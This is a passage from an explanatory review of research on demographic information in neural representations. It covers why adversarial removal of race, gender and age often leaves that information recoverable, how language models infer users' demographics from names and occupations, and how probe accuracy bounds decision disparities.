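Adversarial training removed some demographic information. In the sentiment task, leakage of race fell from 64.5% to 56.0%, while accuracy on sentiment fell by 2.7 points. In the mention task, leakage of race fell from 71.5% to 63.1%. But leakage of gender fell only from 60.1% to 58.5%, and leakage of age from 59.4% to 57.3%, although the adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in these cases too.

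### How an adversary can fail while the information remains

The encoder is trained to raise the adversary's loss, which isn't the same as discarding information. The usual loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the adversary assigned to the right answer. An adversary that assigns 50% to each of two answers has a loss of 0.69, while one that assigns only 10% to the right answer has a loss of 2.30. The objective therefore rewards the encoder more for making the adversary assign a high probability to the wrong answer than for removing the information the adversary uses.

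Suppose the adversary has learned that a positive number means a Black author. The encoder can make it wrong every time by reversing the sign, but a probe trained on the new representations will still predict race perfectly. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder can reverse the sign again. Over many rounds, the adversary's accuracy may average about 50% even though the representations have lost no information about race.

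Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues encountered a similar problem. Part of their training objective penalised the encoder whenever the adversary assigned a high probability to the correct group. With only two groups, the encoder learned representations that made the adversary predict the opposite group, and a newly trained probe could still recover the attribute. This explains how an adversary's score can mislead, although Elazar and Goldberg did not establish that it was the cause in their models.

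Other researchers had taken the adversary's score at face value. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained a model to predict the star ratings of Trustpilot reviews while hiding the reviewer's gender, age and country. The scores below come from the classifiers trained alongside the model.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
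|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Age | 57.8% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Country | 20.0% | 53.4% | 28.1% |

Li and colleagues concluded that their method hides much of the users' personal information without harming the sentiment task. But they didn't train a new probe, so the 62.5% for gender shows only that one adversary failed, not that the information about gender was gone. Another of their results doesn't depend on whether the information was removed. Adding an adversary for gender and age when training a model to label parts of speech raised its accuracy on African-American Vernacular English, which it had not trained on, from 71.7% to 77.0%.

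Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, criticised Li and colleagues on this point and trained a new attacker from scratch after freezing the main model. They found only modest leakage in British Trustpilot reviews. The attacker identified the reviewer's age group 61.8% of the time and gender 59.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% and 58.8% for always guessing the larger group. Blog posts leaked more. The attacker recovered gender with 63.9% accuracy from a model trained to sort posts by topic, close to the 65.7% of a classifier trained on gender directly. Adversarial training changed the attacker's average accuracy on the reviews by a percentage point or less in each of five countries.

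### Stronger adversaries

If one adversary misses something, a better one might catch it. Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways of strengthening theirs.

They first increased the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. None of the larger adversaries improved on the original for race. For gender, the largest worked best and reduced the probe's accuracy to 55.4%. But for age, the largest was one of the worst, and 500 units worked best.

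Other runs used values of λ between 0.5 and 5. At the highest value, the age probe's accuracy fell to 53.2%, but accuracy on the mention task also fell, from 74.7% to 69.0%. On the sentiment task, the model learned nothing at that value, and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

Finally, they used several adversaries at once with different random starting weights, hoping that each would detect a different trace of the attribute. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. Two did worse than one for race, and with ten the main task could not be trained at all. On the skewed sentiment data, one adversary lowered the probe's accuracy for race from 73.5% to 60.6% and five lowered it to 58.6%, but all the larger adversaries did worse than the original.

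In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) suggest that extra adversaries add so little because they all receive the same representations and have the same design. They therefore tend to learn the same features and behave like a single adversary. To counter this, Han, Baldwin and Cohn penalized overlap between the internal representations of any two adversaries.

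Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on a skewed set of the same race-labelled tweets, with DeepMoji as a frozen encoder and two trainable layers on top. A new linear probe on the last of these layers recovered race 85.6% of the time without adversarial training, 84.3% with one adversary and 84.5% with three diverse ones. Deleting the linear traces of race after training lowered the probe's accuracy to 66.6%. They think adversarial training had little effect partly because the encoder was frozen, and that an encoder has to change during this training to lose the attribute.

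The model nevertheless treated the two groups much more equally. The gap in accuracy between the dialects fell from 31.8 points to 8.4 for tweets of one sentiment and from 48.4 points to 24.7 for tweets of the other. Overall accuracy rose by about three points. Disparities in a model's predictions can therefore shrink by about half or more even when race remains almost as easy to detect from its representations as before.

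Stronger adversarial training also failed for Song and Shmatikov. Adversarial training lowered a fresh probe's accuracy at identifying who wrote a tweet from 38.5% to 34.3%, but accuracy on the main task, predicting age, fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. Yelp reviewers became easier to identify when the adversary had more weight. Song and Shmatikov then trained another network to convert the altered representations into something like the originals and probed the result. For Yelp, the probe's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.4%, not far below the 33.1% it had reached before any adversarial training. The conversion can't recover information that is no longer there, so the altered representations must still have contained some of the information in a form that the first probe couldn't use.

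### What the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoders kept some demographic information even about the tweets they were trained on. When probes were trained and tested on separate parts of the training data, their accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four combinations of task and attribute. This ruled out the first explanation they considered for the leftover information in the sentiment model, which was that the encoder had overfit, removing race completely from its training tweets but not from new ones.

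An LSTM encoder has two parts, the word embeddings and the network that combines them in sequence. The researchers took one encoder with high leakage and one with low leakage and swapped their parts. The high-leakage embeddings gave 59.3% with the low-leakage network, and the high-leakage network gave 67.8% with the low-leakage embeddings. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined the words.

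They also repeated the training ten times and looked at the tweets on which at least nine of the ten probes agreed. There were 946 of these in a test set of about 10,000, and the probes classified 776 of them correctly. Many contained real signs of dialect, though not the most obvious ones, such as the words or spellings "Naw" and "Bestfrand" and the grammar of "Going over Bae house".

This suggested that the adversary has few chances to remove race from the embeddings of rare words, because training adjusts a word's embedding only when the word occurs. If so, tweets that the probes reliably classify should contain rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and a statistical test confirmed that they do. This does not prove the explanation, because unusual spellings are both rare and strong evidence of dialect, and their link to race might survive for the second reason alone.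 Rare words could in any case explain only part of the leakage, because the embeddings contributed less to it than the network did.

### Does the leakage generalise?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned the results for gender and age. The tweets behind those results came from only 436 people, who contributed up to 1,000 each. A probe might therefore pick up subjects or habits that happen to distinguish the men from the women in this sample but not in others.

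Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiment and tested the trained probes on other collections of text. For the encoder without adversarial training, accuracy on gender fell from 56.8% on the original collection to between 50.3% and 51.6% on two new sets of tweets and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy on age fell from 67.9% to between 50.3% and 51.0% on the blogs, reviews and posts. They also showed 28 people tweets that the probes had classified correctly and with high confidence, and asked them to judge the writers' gender. The ratings for male and female writers did not differ significantly. They conclude that the probes relied on quirks of one sample, and that the leakage would not bias the model's decisions about new texts.

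The tests show that those probes didn't generalise, but the representations of the new texts may still have contained information about gender. Nobody trained a new probe on them, and gender might affect different numbers in the representation of a hotel review than in that of a tweet. The original probes also had some success with new authors, since the 56.8% and 67.9% come from a test set that shared no authors with the training data. But the 10,000 tweets in that set could have come from as few as ten people, so chance may have played a large part.

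Barrett and colleagues did not re-examine race, for which the evidence is stronger. The race-labelled corpus covers 2.8 million users, so a probe has little opportunity to learn individual users' habits, and the 59.7% result came from tweets that were new to the encoder. Barrett and colleagues do not dispute that adversarial training can leave information behind, but they advise testing a probe on new samples and in other domains before claiming that a model is biased.

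### Newer encoders

In some tests, probes have recovered demographics more accurately from more capable encoders. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the tweet experiments with BERT, their probe recovered race 81.2% of the time from the model trained for sentiment, compared with 64.5% for the LSTM. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 68.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 60.1% for age.

They then tried a form of adversarial training that rewards the encoder for making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong. This removes the incentive to reverse the sign, because an adversary is most uncertain when it answers 50–50. They also inserted an extra network, the scrubber, between the encoder and the task classifier. Fresh probes on the scrubber's output scored 50.8% for gender and 54.7% for age, with almost no loss of accuracy on mentions. Race was still recoverable at 58.2%. The researchers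 offer a proof that their method leaks nothing, but it assumes an adversary that reaches the best possible accuracy throughout training, and the failures of adversarial training occur because real adversaries don't.

The result also depends on which representation is probed. The scrubber's output revealed little about gender, but a probe still reached an F1 score of 62.3 on the encoder's output, one step earlier in the same model.

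In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a modern language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to summarise hospital notes, with an adversary that predicted the patient's recorded race from the model's representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) before the summary. The five racial groups were equally common, so guessing would score 20%. Without the adversary's influence, a newly trained linear probe scored 23.0%, so there was little information about race to remove. After 1,200 steps of adversarial training, the linear probe scored 20.3% and a nonlinear probe scored 20.6%. After 2,000 steps, both were back near 23%.

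A system might instead store the average of all the token representations, which is a common way to index documents for search. A linear probe on that average identified race about 32% of the time, even in the version of the model that had passed the test on the last token. Training the adversary on the average hardly helped, and the probe still identified race 30.8% of the time in the best version.

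Adversarial training can also leave recoverable demographic information in models that don't process language. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary predicted demographic attributes less and less accurately during training, but a separate classifier could still recover considerable information about them. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested ensembles of adversaries on chest X-rays at three settings, and only the strongest setting hid demographic information in the final test. Nonlinear probes in that study also found demographic information that linear probes had missed.

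A model's output may still reveal demographic information even when its representations hide it well. Liu and colleagues trained another classifier to predict race from the finished summaries alone. Its accuracy was 29.9% on summaries from the model that had passed the last-token test and 29.8% on summaries that hospital staff had written.

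## How language models represent the people they read about and talk to

The encoders that Elazar and Goldberg trained kept demographic information that they didn't need for their tasks. Such information is more useful to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in text by a vast number of writers. Information about the writer often improves the prediction.

### Why next-word prediction rewards tracking the writer

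Suppose every writer belongs to group A or group B. Let x be the text so far and w a possible next word. The rules of probability give

P(w | x) = P(A | x) × P(w | A, x) + P(B | x) × P(w | B, x)

The best prediction is therefore an average of the two groups' next-word probabilities, weighted by the probability of each group given the text so far. The weights come from Bayes' rule, as in the example where three cues raised the odds from even to 8 to 1.

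Take a text that ends "On Saturday I went hiking with my". Suppose that women write "husband" next 20% of the time and "wife" 1% of the time, and that men do the reverse. A model that ignored every clue to the writer's gender would give each word 10.5%. If the earlier text makes it 8/9 likely that the writer is a woman, the best predictions are

- "husband": 8/9 × 20% + 1/9 × 1% = 17.9%
- "wife": 8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 20% = 3.1%

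The training loss is again −ln p, where p is now the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Using the clues lowers the loss from 2.25 to 1.72 when the next word is "husband" and raises it from 2.25 to 3.47 when it is "wife". Since "husband" is almost six times as likely as "wife", the average loss over all the words that might come next falls by about 0.06.

Probabilities about which group a writer belongs to help a language model predict text only where the groups would continue it differently. Men and women continue "The capital of France is" in the same way, so the probabilities make no difference there. The continuations may differ only later in the text, so a clue about the writer's group in the first paragraph may not matter until the third.

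The same equation applies to the people a text describes, with A and B as groups of subjects instead of groups of writers. A biography of someone who attended a women's college will probably continue with "she".

### What the derivation leaves open

The equation describes the best possible predictor, and real networks fall short of it. A network might also predict well by using shortcuts, such as a direct link between "sorority" and "boyfriend", without any general estimate of gender.

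More seriously, the equation holds for any division of writers into groups, even by whether they were born on an odd or even date, so it can't show that a network sorts people by gender or race. The network might instead track finer categories, such as people who post about weightlifting, and a probe for gender could then succeed because those categories correlate with gender.

Experiments on artificial data suggest that networks track hidden variables of this general kind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on sequences from processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a sequence keeps a running probability for each hidden state, and the researchers recovered these probabilities from the networks' activations with linear regression. In one process, different sets of probabilities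 sometimes led to the same next-symbol prediction, but the network still represented them differently, as one would expect if it kept information for later use.

Off-the-shelf language models can do something similar with sequences they have never seen. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models 20,000 letters at a time from 40 artificial processes. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the ideal predictor's probabilities with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models' predictions alone would not have shown this, because in most cases Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a simple method that uses only the last few letters.

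In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), Jerpelea used messier data, closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while one of eight hidden settings influenced its choice of words, and Jerpelea trained a small network on the result. A linear readout identified the current setting 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how each setting affected the text. The R² was only 0.49. The network therefore tracked the hidden variable, but imperfectly. None of the hidden variables in these three studies was demographic.

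### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. The list has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Each layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + uᵢ

Here hᵢ is the list that enters layer i and uᵢ is the layer's update, which can also use information from earlier tokens. Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

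A linear probe converts a weighted sum of the numbers in hᵢ into a probability, for example that the user is a woman. The weights define a *direction*, and moving hᵢ in that direction raises the probability. The model's own layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can easily use an attribute that varies along a direction, though the probe doesn't show whether they do.

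A straight line may also be only an approximation of how a model represents a trait. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model's estimates of the mean and spread of its input data lie on smooth but curved surfaces.

### When models acquire this information

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), an early study of the question, probed encoders similar to BERT for the gender or age of people who had written product reviews and social media posts. These encoders learn mainly by filling in missing words, and the argument about next words applies to missing words too. F1 scores for gender ranged from about 57 for Facebook posts by members of Congress to 81 for posts by other public figures. The mix of men and women differed between the two sets, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but formal writing may reveal less about the writer's gender.

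Lauscher and colleagues also compared versions of one encoder, RoBERTa, trained on different amounts of text. The average F1 score rose by 2.6 points as the training text grew from one million to ten million words, by another 2.0 at 100 million, 0.3 at one billion and 8.6 at 30 billion. Scores on a test of grammatical knowledge improved much earlier. The F1 scores showed no sign of levelling off, but the late jump may exaggerate the effect of quantity, because the largest version came from another team and was trained on a wider range of text.

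Most of these encoders held somewhat more demographic information in their later layers, but this information was much more spread out than grammatical information. Further training on tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering did not add demographic information, and sometimes removed part of it from the last five to ten layers.

### From stated identity to names and jobs

The most direct evidence about chatbots comes from *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). The study covers four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B from the United States.

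The researchers wrote 2,500 messages to train their probes, in which users stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). The messages also mentioned other people with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that a probe had to distinguish the user's attributes from other people's. Another 500 messages gave no demographic information. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each message and trained a linear probe for each attribute.

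The probes averaged at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo, on the same scale as the résumé classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores aren't surprising, since the messages contained the answers. Testing the same probes on messages that gave only a name or an occupation was more interesting.

For Magistral, the gender probe scored 0.989 on first names common among American men or women, and the race probe scored 0.984 on surnames common among Black or White Americans. A classifier that only detected the word "woman" could not have told the first names apart. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) similarly argues of other probes that success on a new kind of text is better evidence than success on more of the same kind, because the telltale wording doesn't carry over.

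The transfer shows that the models represent a male name and a stated male identity in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that they attach the gender to the user, because the probe might respond to any male name in the text. The researchers' examples of name prompts, such as one in which Connor introduces himself, don't rule this out because they mention nobody other than the user.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' scores for 50 occupations with American labour statistics. The correlations below compare rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

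| Model | Gender score and share of women in the job | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

When a user mentions being a nurse, the model's representation of the user shifts towards "female" roughly in line with the share of nurses who are women. The model is applying a statistic about a group to one person, who may be a man.

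The pattern extends to tastes and possessions. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had rated how strongly they associated 59 items, such as sports, clothes and vehicles, with a gender, race or class. For pairs of items that people clearly distinguished, GPT-OSS's ordering matched theirs 80.3% of the time for gender and race and 68.3% for class, compared with 50% for guessing. The match rate varied a good deal by category, and was only 51.2% for clothes and class.

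OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look there for the source of these associations. They took passages that mentioned particular jobs and sports and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing each one. The share of women in the text correlated with OLMo's gender scores at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. One would expect this pattern in a network that had learned to predict the text. But they acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish that the text caused the pattern. Establishing that would require changing the training text and retraining the model.

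### How a job changes the gender encoded for a name

A person's name and job can suggest different genders. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) examined how four open models combine the two. They took the difference between the representations of the two words in each of nine pairs, such as "she" and "he", and used the line along which these differences varied most as a gender direction. Then they measured where 470 first names fell along it.

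A name's position along one line in the model's representation space correlated with the percentage of Americans with that name who are female, at 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. In Llama, this position alone predicted a name's usual gender with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the full representation, so most of the usable information about gender lay along that line.

An and colleagues then added a job, as in "Jody is a nurse", and measured the name's representation where the name recurred later in the prompt. Jobs held mostly by women moved it towards the female end, and jobs held mostly by men moved it towards the male end. The probability that the model would answer "female" moved as well. In three of the four models, the effect was strongest for ambiguous names.

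Bayes' rule also implies that a person's job should matter less when their name is strongly gendered. Suppose men outnumber women four to one in some job. If a name is equally common among men and women, learning that someone with that name has the job lowers the probability that they are a woman from 50% to 20%. If 99% of people with the name are women, the probability falls only to 96%. The fourth model, OLMo-7B, was an exception, in that the job could override even a strongly gendered name.

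*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a similar inference through a model's individual neurons. The user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, which forces the model to state a gender. One of the neurons involved, in layer 27, responds to gender markers, even though lifting weights isn't explicitly about gender. The paper describes the example as contrived.

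### Stated identity and ordinary conversation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether probes trained on artificial introductions also work on ordinary conversations, in which people rarely list their gender, race and class. They covered 13 user attributes, including demographic ones and others such as trust in AI. To label the conversations, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and took its most probable answer, so the probes had to predict the model's inferences whether or not those were correct.

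The probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 score of 0.99 on new artificial introductions but only 0.43 on real conversations. Scores also fell for two other models. Probes trained on conversations scored 0.70 on conversations and 0.72 on the introductions. The labels could explain part of the drop, since the introductions state the person's identity, while a forced answer about a stranger may be close to a guess. The result still limits what one can conclude from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, because their prompts about names and jobs were short first-person introductions, much like the messages they trained the probes on.

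Other work suggests that direct and indirect cues lead to partly different representations. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes one set of probes for patients' stated race and another for indirect evidence of it, such as language or country. The two sets overlapped only partly in the neurons they identified. The indirect probe for White patients responded strongly to terms connected with Russia, because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in that dataset. A probe labelled "White" can therefore measure something closer to whether a patient speaks Russian.

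Holmov and colleagues also found that the average user representation in each of their three models corresponded to a male, European, middle-income and apolitical user. This resembles the male, high-income user that several chatbots described when Panda and colleagues asked who had written a neutral question. However, harmless intentions were the only attribute of the average user identified with high confidence, and the average depends on which conversations were included.

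### Showing users how the model represents them

Users might want to see how a chatbot represents them if its answers depend on that representation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window with a side panel that displays the age, gender, education and social class that probes read from the model's residual stream. The display changes during the conversation. Users can also fix an attribute at a chosen value and ask for a new answer.

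Chen and colleagues studied Llama-2-Chat 13B. They had no real conversations with users whose demographics were known, so they used two language models to generate them, instructing the models to make each conversation reflect the user's assigned attribute. Garg later trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short letter sequences from the same conversations.

| Attribute | Probe on the model | Word and letter counts alone |
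|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education (three levels) | 96% | 97% |
| Class (three levels) | 97% | 96% |

The counts did about as well as the probes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that Llama has an internal model of its user. As Garg points out, it doesn't rule one out either, because the invented users made it obvious who they were. When Garg trained the classifier on one language model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so the classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

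Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel's accuracy averaged 78% across age group, gender and education. But a panel that always showed "adult, female, college-educated" would have scored at least 82%, because all 19 participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women. Over the whole conversation, the panel was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

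Chen and colleagues found better evidence by changing the representation. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated answers after pushing the residual stream towards one group or its opposite. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the groups for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some answers also changed in ways nobody had requested. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's class set to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

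One participant, a man, asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after setting his class to low. When he asked about outfits, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the panel showed him as female. The panel was wrong about his gender but seemed to match the model's behavior. Three participants received more detailed answers with the gender set to male. A fourth, a woman, was sad to find that she also got better answers that way. These are anecdotes from a small, highly educated group. Several participants disliked seeing the inferences at all, but most wanted to keep the panel and the controls.

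### From the representation to the advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed the representation too, using a technique called *steering*. They added a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets how far to move along it. The researchers then asked the model whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As α increased along the race direction, the answers moved steadily from one country to the other. Steering for gender changed the model's guess of the user's name between Luna and Max, and steering for class changed its guess between the South Bronx and Manhattan.

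Changing the encoded attribute changes the output, so the model uses the attribute causally. But each question asks the model to guess something closely tied to that attribute, so the answers don't show that the model uses the same direction when it gives advice or assesses an applicant. Testing that would require patching and ablation experiments on those tasks.

The researchers studied advice by looking at outputs. Some chatbots store facts about a user as "memory" and add them to later conversations. The researchers put a sport into this memory and asked which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit the user. They asked about each of 200 such pairs five times.

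According to the paper's main text, GPT-5 chose the male-typed job in 82.7% of cases when the user's sport was associated with men and in 62.5% when it was associated with women. The paper's methods section and a caption instead describe these figures as the share of answers that matched the stereotype. On that reading, GPT-5 chose the male-typed job for 37.5% of users whose sport was associated with women. The gap between the two groups is about 20 percentage points on the first reading and 45 on the second.

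When users asked the same question "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to answer and requested more information more than 98% of the time. A test that used only stated gender would therefore have detected almost no problem, even though the advice changed with an indirect cue to gender.

The researchers had no access to GPT-5's residual stream, so they couldn't check directly whether it inferred the user's gender and acted on it. A sport could also affect career advice directly, for instance if the model associates boxing with physical work. The sport would then act as a proxy for gender and produce a disparity without the model using any representation of gender. A first name is a cleaner cue because it carries less information about a person's interests. With only a name in memory, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and Zumba twice as often for women's names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo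 and powerlifting more than twice as often for men's.

Researchers can separate the effect of a demographic cue from the effect of what a model infers from it by measuring both. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tests how models' responses vary with the race a cue was meant to suggest and with the race the model inferred. Where inferred race had a significant effect, that effect was consistently larger than the effect of intended race, even with the text's reading level held constant. This is consistent with the inference influencing the response, but it doesn't establish causation, because another feature of the text could affect both.

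An and colleagues inserted each of their 470 names into the same biographies, from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how strongly recognition depended on the name's usual gender, and how strongly the probability of the right answer depended on the name's position along the model's internal gender direction. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral.

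Nurses and accountants were large exceptions. Llama was much better at recognising nurses with women's names (a correlation of 0.66), but the name's position along the gender direction was only weakly related to the probability of "nurse" (0.12). For accountants, a more male representation went with a higher probability of "accountant" (−0.42), but recognition hardly depended on the name's gender (−0.10). Anyone who used the gender direction to look for biased decisions would have underestimated the bias for nurses and wrongly identified bias for accountants.

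## Whether encoded information must affect decisions

An and colleagues found that the encoded gender of a name poorly predicted which decisions about nurses and accountants were biased. Elazar and Goldberg had assumed a closer connection between encoding and decisions, inferring from the leakage in their encoders that text classifiers "likely condition on demographic attributes".

Demographic information encoded in a representation doesn't necessarily affect decisions, because a classifier may not use it. The amount of this information in the representation limits how large a disparity between groups can be, but there may be no disparity.

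### From probe accuracy to a limit on disparity

Suppose half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. For any set S of representations, let P_A(S) be the share of group A whose representations fall in S, and P_B(S) the share of group B. The *total variation distance* between the groups is the largest difference that any choice of S can produce:

d = max over S of |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|

It is 0 if the two groups' representations are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap.

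A probe amounts to a choice of S, because it guesses A for the representations in S and B for the rest. It is right about a share P_A(S) of group A and 1 − P_B(S) of group B, so

accuracy = ½ P_A(S) + ½ (1 − P_B(S)) = ½ (1 + P_A(S) − P_B(S))

The best choice of S makes the difference equal to d, so the best possible probe has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2.

The representations a screener accepts are also a choice of S, so its disparity is |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|, which by definition can't exceed d. The same limit applies to partly random decisions, because they average over several choices of S.

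Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, prove the limit by using the decision itself as a probe for group membership. Suppose a screener selects 70% of men and 40% of women for interviews. A probe that labels everyone selected as a man and everyone rejected as a woman will be right for 70% of the men and 60% of the women, or 65% overall. A disparity of 30 percentage points therefore guarantees that some probe can reach at least 65% accuracy. If the groups differ in size, the same argument holds for the average of the two groups' accuracies.

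Anyone who has the screener's decisions can calculate the disparity directly. The limit is more useful to a company that sells representations without knowing how buyers will use them, the case Madras and colleagues have in mind. No buyer can produce a disparity above d for the population in question, whether they want only accurate predictions or want to discriminate.

### Why a weak probe certifies nothing

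Elazar and Goldberg's probe recovered race from their sentiment encoder 64.5% of the time, so d was at least 2 × 0.645 − 1 = 0.29. After adversarial training the probe's accuracy was 56.0%, which puts d at 0.12 or more. (With about 10,000 test tweets, sampling error could move these values of d by roughly 0.02 either way.)

A decision based on the adversarially trained encoder might still have a disparity above 12 points. The disparity cannot exceed d, but a probe gives only a minimum value for d, because a better probe might exist. A probe of the same encoder reached 59.7% on new tweets, so d was at least 0.19 for those tweets. Even a probe that scores exactly 50% shows only that d is at least 0, which is true of every representation.

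The accuracy of the best possible probe of a given kind limits the disparity that classifiers of the same kind can have when they use the same representation. If the best possible linear probe has 56% accuracy, no linear classifier can have a disparity above 12 points, because a classifier with a larger disparity would itself be a more accurate linear probe. This limit is guaranteed only if the probe is known to be the best of its kind. Elazar and Goldberg used the same design for their probe and their sentiment classifier, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the most accurate probe of that design.

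A probe on an early layer may find a great deal of demographic information that never reaches the decision, because later layers can discard it. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses the fact that the distance between two groups' predictions can't exceed the distance between their representations. The same holds from one layer to the next, provided the later layer works only from the earlier one.

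### Large leaks without disparity, and small leaks with it

A representation can leak an attribute completely without affecting the decision. In the earlier example of an encoder that records sentiment in one number and dialect in another, d is 1, so a disparity of 100 points is possible. But the sentiment classifier does not use the dialect number, so its disparity in balanced data is zero.

At the other extreme, a classifier may rely entirely on a very small amount of demographic information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 male applicants and none of 1,000 female applicants mention a certain club, and the representation records only whether they mention it. The best probe predicts "man" for applicants who mention the club and "woman" for everyone else. It is right about 5% of the men and all the women, so its overall accuracy is 52.5%, which is easy to mistake for chance. A classifier that selects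 only applicants who mention the club would select 50 men and no women.

The disparity is only five percentage points, which is within the limit, but every interview goes to a man. When a screener rejects nearly everybody, two groups' interview rates can differ by a few percentage points even though one rate is many times the other.

Trained classifiers show a similar separation between leakage and unequal treatment. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared several training methods on the race-labelled tweets and on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. For each sentiment or occupation, they measured the gap between two groups in how often the model correctly identified it, then combined the gaps into one score, giving large gaps extra weight.

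| Training method | Tweets: leakage of race | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage of gender | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Adjusting how often each group is sampled | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Supplying the group as an input | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |
| Mixing the groups' representations | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

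Adjusting the sampling removed about three-quarters of the gap on tweets without reducing leakage. Mixing the groups' representations greatly reduced leakage in the biographies, but the gap grew slightly. Unlike a classifier that does not use leaked information, the model that received the group as an input was designed to use it to make fairer predictions. A model can therefore use an attribute deliberately and still have a smaller gap.

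Shen and colleagues report almost no correlation between low leakage and small gaps (0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies). These figures depend heavily on which methods they compared. They sorted the methods into five families, fitted a distribution to each family's results, and computed the correlation from 20,000 simulated points per family. Because the points are simulated from those results, their number adds no evidence about other methods.

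*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) cites this work as helping to establish that leakage and fairness are independent. That claim is too strong, because leakage and demographic parity can't be fully independent. A disparity of 30 points makes a probe accuracy of 65% possible. The limit d does not apply to the gaps in Shen and colleagues' study, which compare people who have the same correct label.

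### Balanced data and equality of odds

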